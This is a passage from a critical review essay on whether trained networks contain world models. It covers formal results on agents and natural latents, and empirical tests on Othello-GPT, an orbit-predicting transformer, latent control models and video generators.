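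The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds, because only the agent's first choice requires knowledge of the hidden world. The result holds even when all states look identical to the agent, which Cifuentes finds counterintuitive. The goals refer to hidden states and have no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can act at random and still have the best possible chance of success, possibly without noticing that it has succeeded. If the goals referred to observations instead, a perfect agent would not always need to know the hidden world, and Cifuentes leaves open how much it would need to know. He adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

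### Recoverable or represented?

We can recover 0.7 from the robot's choices, but this does not show that anything inside the robot represents 0.7. Suppose its policy is a table that gives "right arm" for every r up to 6 and "left arm" from 7 onwards. The recovery works perfectly, although no entry contains a probability. Changing one entry would leave the others the same, whereas if the robot calculated its choices from a stored 0.7, changing that number would change many choices together.

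Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows it in any deeper sense. Older theorems in decision theory show that someone who chooses consistently acts as if they had certain beliefs, which may be false. The result of Richens and colleagues is still stronger, because the probabilities recovered from the policy must be close to the true ones.

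The recovery also doesn't meet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model, which requires a simple function that computes the model from a network's activity. Richens and colleagues recover the model by comparing the agent's answers across many different goals, so it need not be present in the activity of any single run. Richens and colleagues reply that the activity must contain the information because the policy depends on it, but a lookup table's output depends on its entries in the same way.

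The number of possible goals is a better reason to expect a network to contain a world model. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so no network could store a separate answer for each. It would have to reuse information across goals, and a probability takes little space to store and is useful for many of them. I find this persuasive up to a point, but it is another form of the compression argument. Training might instead find a patchwork of rules that works for the goals people test.

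Even a stored table of transition probabilities might have no structure. For the three balls on the board, it would be a single table over their joint states that doesn't mark the balls as separate objects. The title "General agents contain world models" is true only if "world model" can mean a table like this.

### Agreement between networks

Another kind of argument starts from the observation that separately trained networks often resemble each other. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough learner is supposed to infer the real things behind them.

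Huh and colleagues measured agreement between two networks by giving both the same items and finding each item's nearest neighbours in each network's activity. The score is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common. If a picture has ten nearest neighbours in each network and three are the same, it scores 0.3. They found that vision networks that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models also arranged captions more similarly to how vision networks arranged the matching pictures. But the highest scores between language and vision were only about 0.16, and the researchers left open whether this meant strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

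Networks could agree because their data overlap. People photograph and write about the same things, and networks learn from overlapping parts of the internet. If cows usually stand on grass in both the pictures and the text, image and text networks will both represent cows as close to grass, although neither cows nor grass causes the other. Two networks trained on the same drivers would both wrongly predict that braking makes children appear. The hypothesis is about a statistical model, and two networks can learn all the same statistics and both be wrong about causes.

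Some agreement between networks doesn't require learning the task. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) built networks with 500 fixed, randomly connected units and a trainable layer of ten numbers, and trained them to predict the next value of chaotic signals. They varied the settings of the fixed part and measured how little they could tell about those settings from the trained layer, on a scale where 1 means nothing detectable. The score rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 during training. It still rose to about 0.85 when they scrambled the order of the values to predict or took them from another signal.

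So a little under half of the increase occurred without any sensible task to learn. The rest appeared only when there was real temporal structure to predict, which gives some support to the idea that learners converge on something in the world. The measure is indirect because it compares how much information about the true state each network's trained layer carries, not how the items are arranged. The networks were also small and received the same kinds of input. A stronger test of the Platonic hypothesis would train networks on data with different accidental correlations and then check whether they predict the same results from interventions.

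### Variables that two predictors must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when agreement about predictions guarantees agreement about latent variables. Two learners, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to a pair of observations X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
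- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Their standard example is a gas that has settled to a single temperature. Once we know the temperature, the detailed states of the molecules in two well-separated regions are independent of each other. Either region alone is enough to determine the temperature. These conditions hold approximately, which is enough for an approximate version of the theorem.

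A biased coin shows why both conditions matter. Suppose Carol tosses it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The exact bias mediates between the two batches but isn't redundant, because for a nearly fair coin the share of heads in a batch typically misses the bias by about 1.6 percentage points. Whether most tosses were heads is nearly redundant, since the two batches usually agree, but it doesn't mediate. Even when we know that most tosses were heads, we should expect many more heads in the second batch if the first had 900 than if it had 550.

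If Alice's variable is natural and Bob's variable satisfies mediation, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. This is because Bob's variable must capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes Alice's variable, since it can be computed from either one. No weaker condition on Alice's variable guarantees this. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her variable can be computed from each.

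This result relies on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and divide the data into those two parts in the same way. A natural latent variable also may not exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined exactly from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that quantity.

Wentworth himself raised a further problem in a LessWrong post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (johnswentworth, 2024), which found that mixing in a tiny probability of something else can undo the result. This is a serious weakness if it affects realistic models, because two learners rarely assign exactly the same probabilities and both should leave some probability for surprises.

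Another difficulty concerned a looser, "stochastic" definition, in which the latent variable can stay partly uncertain after we see the data. The post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that whenever a variable of this kind exists, so does one of the stricter kind, with a comparable error. One step of the proof was invalid and its authors could not repair it, but they announced a new proof a year later. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports that a long numerical search found no counterexample, though larger cases were hard to check.

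Even where the theorem applies, the learners may disagree about causes. Suppose barometers in two houses always show the same reading. That reading is a natural latent variable, so any two learners who predict the barometers perfectly must share it. Alice may think that air pressure moves both needles, while Bob thinks that the first needle moves the second through a hidden wire. Their predictions will match until somebody pushes the first needle, when Bob will expect the second needle to move and Alice will not.

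## What networks trained on motion, maps and games have learned

Researchers have to test a particular trained network to find out what it has learned, because general arguments about what learners must encode do not settle the question. The tests differ in what they can show. Suppose a network has learned to predict films of a pendulum, and we want to know whether it uses the bob's angle and angular velocity.

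| Test | What we do with the pendulum network | What a good result can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Read the angle from its activity | The network may not use the angle |
| Intervention on the activity | Change the angle in its activity and watch the next frame | The network may use the angle only for this task |
| Inductive bias probe | Train copies on a few examples of new tasks that depend on the state, such as predicting the bob's height | Its forecasts may drift over many steps |
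| Rollout | Feed it its own predictions for many steps and compare them with the real swing | It may be continuing a familiar curve, with no rule for a cut string |

Networks often do well on the first two tests. Their results on the other two are mixed, and researchers disagree about how to interpret them.

### Othello and taxi routes

The best-known positive result comes from Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. It learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activity. When Li and colleagues edited that activity until the probes read a different board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board. The network was therefore using the board information to predict the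 next move.

Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe works well if it labels each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. According to a 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong, the network computes the board with many narrow rules, a "bag of heuristics", instead of one general procedure.

Also in 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks gave good routes with almost no illegal turns. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same continuations, but the networks often treated them differently. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions contained streets that do not exist. The networks also handled detours badly.

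A year later Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test of how a network generalises from very little data, the inductive bias probe. For Othello it has four steps:

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all sequences of moves leading to the same board share a label.
2. Train a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences.
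3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 random labellings, starting from the original network each time.

If the network generalises by board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same prediction in every copy, while two that lead to different boards should often get different predictions. Each property has its own score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

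In ordinary play, the Othello-trained transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. But on the inductive bias probe it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while a transformer with no training in Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning the game had not made the transformer's generalisations depend more on the board.

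Vafa and colleagues also tried a simpler problem in which an agent moves left and right along a line of two to five positions. Scores were high for the shortest lines and fell as the lines grew. With five positions, an older type of recurrent network scored 0.78 and 0.92, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. This makes sense because a transformer, unlike a recurrent network, can look back at earlier moves.

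The Othello networks seem to have grouped boards partly by their legal moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they had different ones. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves. Knowing the legal moves is enough to choose the next move, and a transformer can work out the one after that from the record of play.

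But the random labels may make the test too harsh. If a network represents the board square by square, two boards that differ in one square produce nearly the same activity. A copy of the network trained on 100 examples will then tend to give them the same label, which lowers the score for telling boards apart. Unlike random labels, most useful properties of a board, such as who has more discs, vary gradually between similar boards.

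Training on Othello helped with properties of that kind. After further training to predict which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one trained from scratch. Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better inductive bias scores also do better on such tasks. They report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but give only their absolute values. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlations for accuracy are negative, so across the ten networks higher inductive bias scores went with lower accuracy. The scores may still measure something real, but these figures don't show that they predict success on new tasks.

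### A transformer trained on orbits

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. They recorded the planets' positions at weekly or six-month intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer to predict the next token. The transformer had 109 million weights, which is tiny by the standards of current language models.

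The model predicted orbits very well, including those of solar systems it had not seen. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of predicting that the planets stay where they are. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

They then ran the inductive bias probe. Each of the 100 new tasks was to predict a weighted sum of the variables in the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives this state directly. The network's predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in nearly the same state.

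In a more direct test, they trained the network to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network received 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system and predicted the rest poorly. After more training on thousands of simulated systems, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance at all. From the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

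The experiment shows that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law. They also conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which goes further than the evidence. The five samples were drawn at random from one test set, and the same network made all the predictions. If no short formula fits those predictions well, the search may return a different poor formula for every sample.

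The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier star hardly does. The force test may therefore be unfair to a network trained only on paths, which doesn't need to represent the planet's mass to predict them. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving the network two correct force values from each test system, so that only the distance was left to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. The formula was then m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, though it does make the force weaker at larger distances.

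A much smaller experiment tested three large language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, without being told what the values were, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three, so it is weak evidence about current models. The task also required applying physics to an unlabelled column of numbers, which is harder than stating Newton's law.

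Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLMs have "mental" models*, report that language models picked a working pulley system over a set of unconnected parts 84 per cent of the time, but then explained their choice as if the parts were connected in both.

### Forces or ellipses

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network failed, starting with its tokens. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Each token started with a random list of numbers, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001.

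The released network learned a map of space only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read each bin's position from the network's token embeddings, R² was about 0.86 for both coordinates, so the typical error was about 37 per cent of the spread in positions. When they mapped a circular orbit through the embeddings, it came out as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network with such a poor map of space can't compute a force that depends on distance. That is plausible but not certain, because later layers could store a better map in a form that a linear probe of the embeddings would miss.

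To see what helps, they trained small transformers on sine waves. With D training tokens and V bins, the shortfall in the map was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times larger, and offsetting this takes about 2.2 times as much data. Representing each token with more than eight numbers hardly helped.

Fewer bins give a better map but less precise positions, and the original bins, each about 2.1 million kilometres wide, were already wide for estimating the force. The Sun's pull changes the Earth's weekly displacement by about 2.2 million kilometres from one week to the next, or roughly one bin. For Neptune, the change is about 900 times smaller. Three successive weekly readings therefore give little information about the force, so a network has to combine many of them.

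The second remedy was to represent coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. The original team had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up during rollouts and can send the planet into the sun or off to infinity. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better forecasts than tokens at every amount of training data they tried.

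Even then, the network did not learn Newton's physics when it received up to 100 past positions. A linear probe could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but it read the force less accurately (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues cut the input to the last two positions, the probe read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9). The long context had led the network to represent something like orbital elements, and the short one something closer to position and velocity.

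Does the short context supply the physics it is meant to reveal? To a large extent, yes. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law is a second-order equation, for which two successive positions are enough, as two angles were for the pendulum. For a short time step Δt,

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. Rearranging the formula shows that the acceleration is approximately a weighted sum of the two inputs and the output. Any network that predicts accurately from two positions therefore has the information from which a linear probe could compute the components of the force. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed that a world model is emergent only if no simple function can compute it from the output. By that standard, finding the force with a linear probe is a weak discovery.

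The new data were also simpler than the original. The star's pull had the same strength in every system, whereas in the earlier experiment the star's mass varied and two positions alone were not enough to determine it. But the network still had to learn from the orbits that the force falls with the square of the distance.

The networks with longer contexts made better forecasts, so prediction error would not have led anyone to the short context either. Errors in the positions largely average out over 100 readings, but with only two readings they carry over directly into the velocity estimate. A scientist who did not already know about forces and chose the network with the best forecasts would have picked one that had learned ellipses.

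The argument for the force-based network is that it could adapt to an intervention. If an asteroid hit a planet and changed its velocity, this network could predict the new orbit from two positions recorded after the impact, while a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based model to generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation and did not test it. They also did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks, so they have shown only that the force can be read from the network.

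### High rewards and poor rollouts

A network that predicts the results of actions should also keep track of the state as the actions take effect. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this on three simple control tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm.

Write s for the state, a for the action and f for the true dynamics. Let r(s) be the code that the network's encoder produces when the environment is in state s, and f̂ the network's own rule for updating its codes. The first condition for a faithful model is

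f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

The second condition is that different states must have different codes. To check the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider give the network a starting code and a series of actions, and it predicts the codes that follow. They compare these predictions with the codes its encoder produces from the real observations. They call the R² between the two "latent rollout consistency", which is 100 per cent after any number of steps for a faithful model. This measure does not test the second condition, so they use probes to check whether the codes contain the physical state.

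DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct images and predict rewards, and trains its controller on sequences that the model generates. TD-MPC2 predicts rewards and future values without reconstructing images. LeWM learns only to predict its own internal representations, and a separate planner uses the trained model to choose actions.

With images as input, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their rollouts were poor. On the cart and pole, TD-MPC2's consistency was only about 30 per cent after ten steps, or a fifth of a second, yet it solved the task. When it received the true positions and velocities instead of images, its consistency was 97 per cent. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training for reward permits shortcuts, or that the parts of the system that choose actions compensate for prediction errors.

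LeWM had the opposite problem. Given images of the same task, it was about 97 per cent consistent after ten steps but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when given the true state. Swinging the pole upright takes much longer than ten steps, so good short forecasts were not enough for planning.

The codes captured velocity less accurately than position. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained probes to read each physical quantity from the codes and compared their errors with those of probes trained on shuffled data, which perform at chance. Errors were mostly 0 to 7 per cent of that baseline for positions and 3 to 22 per cent for velocities, and the image-based models did worse on velocity. When they reduced the input of TD-MPC2 and LeWM to a single frame, the velocity error rose to about 130 per cent of the baseline because, as with the pendulum, one frame doesn't show how fast a pole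 is moving.

Supplying the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's consistency from about 30 to 81 per cent, but it did not help DreamerV3, and LeWM's reward stayed low. Missing velocities are therefore only part of the explanation. In another experiment, the network received the true state after it had passed through an invertible scrambling function. LeWM could still solve the task with one layer of scrambling, but not with two. The scrambling preserved all the information, but the training method did not recover it well enough.

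They also showed that neither probes nor rollouts are enough alone. They gave a planner the real simulator and then damaged it. Adding noise to the dynamics reduced the reward, even though probes still decoded every variable perfectly. Corrupting only the encoder made consistency collapse, but the reward could stay high, so low consistency is not always a practical problem.

The test data may partly explain the poor rollouts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested all the systems on random actions, but DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn largely from their own increasingly skilled behaviour, so some of the test states may have been unfamiliar to them. The researchers present the results as counterexamples to the assumption that success implies an accurate model, and do not claim that every such system fails in this way.

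### When the background changes colour

Robot planners need forecasts that survive changes in the scene. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, built a set of shared test environments in which researchers can alter colours, shapes, sizes and physical properties one at a time. They tested three world models on Push-T, the task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target. PLDM, like LeWM, learns its visual features from the task data, whereas DINO-WM's features are pretrained. Success rates in per cent were as follows:

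| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of the pusher | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Colour of the background | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Size of the pusher | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Shape of the pusher | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Shape of the block | 12 | 14 | 8 |

Background colour does not affect how a block moves, so the drop in success from 50.8 to 6 per cent is strong evidence that LeWM and PLDM rely on surface statistics. DINO-WM's success rate fell little when the pusher changed colour, though it started from a lower rate. In a standard test in the same paper, LeWM succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts and DINO-WM in 92, so the conditions behind the table were much harder even without any changes. The table is good evidence of brittleness but not of these systems' general success rates.

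Maes and colleagues also compared prediction errors for plans that succeeded and plans that failed, and found that the two sets largely overlapped for both LeWM and PLDM. A small average error is therefore a poor predictor of whether a plan will work, perhaps because the average gives the same weight to details that don't affect the plan.

One remedy is to train the network to ignore what is irrelevant to the task. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds an encoder based on bisimulation, which merges states that have the same rewards and lead to the same futures. On Push-T with only 1,000 training samples, DINO-WM lost an average of 47.6 per cent of its normal success rate under five kinds of visual change, while the version with the new encoder lost 7.8 per cent. With moving distractors, the losses were 75 and 17 per cent.

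How researchers collect the data may matter as much as the training method. According to Tech Times, David Klindt and colleagues proved in 2026 that a related method recovers the true variables if the data cover the possible states evenly and certain other conditions hold.

V-JEPA 2.1 (2026), a larger model from a series that Meta trained on internet video, predicts the content of a scene in a learned representation instead of pixels. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compares it with the real simulator, which makes perfect predictions, on sixteen robot tasks. The learned model could guide planning only when the target was close to the end of the trajectory it predicted. This is consistent with LeWM's difficulty with the cart and pole, where the forecasts were good but too short for the task.

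### Video generators

In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated films of simple shapes that moved and collided. The generators were accurate for speeds and sizes within the training range but failed outside it, and larger networks with more data did not solve the problem. They improved on new combinations of familiar objects when the training films contained more combinations. The generated motion often resembled the closest training example, and the generators matched examples more by colour than by shape. The lookup table for pendulum frames fails in a similar way when someone cuts the string.

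These were small systems built for the experiment, while commercial video generators learn from far more varied video. In *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that leading generators, such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, handle gravity, collisions and hidden objects without explicit instruction. They also point out that most large generators use the earlier frames themselves as the state, rather than a compact one, so memory use and computation grow with the length of the video.

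Other evaluations of large generators are less favourable. According to Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, Saman Motamed and colleagues found that visually convincing models violate basic physical principles. The survey *World Models* (June 2026) concludes that current generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025) reports a similar gap between how realistic the videos look and how well they obey physics, including in comparisons with real experiments.

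A network may have a model of a physical law even if it sometimes breaks that law. People also draw the wrong path for a pendulum bob after its string is cut. Better evidence would come from changing one physical condition at a time, as Kang and colleagues did, but this is difficult with commercial video generators because they take instructions in words. Wang and colleagues observe that an apple may fall in a generated video because of the physics of the scene or because the prompt described the fall. One way to separate these explanations would be to give the generator the opening frames of a real experiment and a prompt that does not mention the outcome.

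### Surprise and contact

Infants look longer at events that seem impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues used a test based on this finding, called a violation-of-expectation test, on V-JEPA, a predecessor of V-JEPA 2.1. A network sees pairs of films, one possible and one impossible, and passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible one. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, summarise the result as evidence of intuitive physics, and add that networks trained to reconstruct pixels scored close to chance.

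The test requires no probe and no extra training, so the expectations must come from what the network has already learned. But the test is undemanding, because a network can notice that an object has vanished without predicting where the object should be a second later or what would happen if somebody moved the screen.

Alrasheed and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 with two similarly large video networks, VideoMAEv2, which reconstructs pixels, and VideoPrism, which learns partly by matching videos with text. They froze each network and trained a small classifier to recognise actions from its codes. The classifiers using V-JEPA codes were better at telling real actions from pretended ones, such as pouring from pretending to pour, where the difference can be physical contact. When the videos were played backwards, these classifiers were also more likely to switch to the opposite action,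 such as from pushing to pulling. V-JEPA's score for such switches was 2.4 times VideoMAEv2's and nine times VideoPrism's.

A network's code for a film can change very little overall and still lose the small differences that distinguish one action from another, so high similarity between codes can be misleading. When Alrasheed and colleagues hid many patches of each film, VideoPrism's codes kept a similarity above 0.98 to the originals, but its accuracy fell to 2.7 per cent. V-JEPA 2.1 still reached 46.1 per cent on the same clips.

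Recognition tests don't measure how well a network can predict the results of an action, so the researchers also attached the same kind of predictor and planner to each frozen network and tested it on a simulated manipulation task. The V-JEPA versions succeeded in almost every attempt, while the others failed in most. This is the study's best evidence that predicting codes instead of pixels helps with planning. The networks also differed in training data, which could explain part of the gap, but the original V-JEPA did about as well as V-JEPA 2 on the recognition tests with roughly a tenth of the data.

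V-JEPA 2 scored lower than VideoMAE v2, the pixel-based network, on Physion++, a set of videos about physical prediction. *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026), by the BAIZ Team, reports scores of 65.2 for V-JEPA 2 and 67.6 for VideoMAE v2, on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. The team then froze V-JEPA 2 and added a module trained to represent objects, their changes over time and the relations between them, which raised the score to 72.2. Part of the improvement may come from the extra supervision about objects and relations that the module received, and all the figures are the developers' own.
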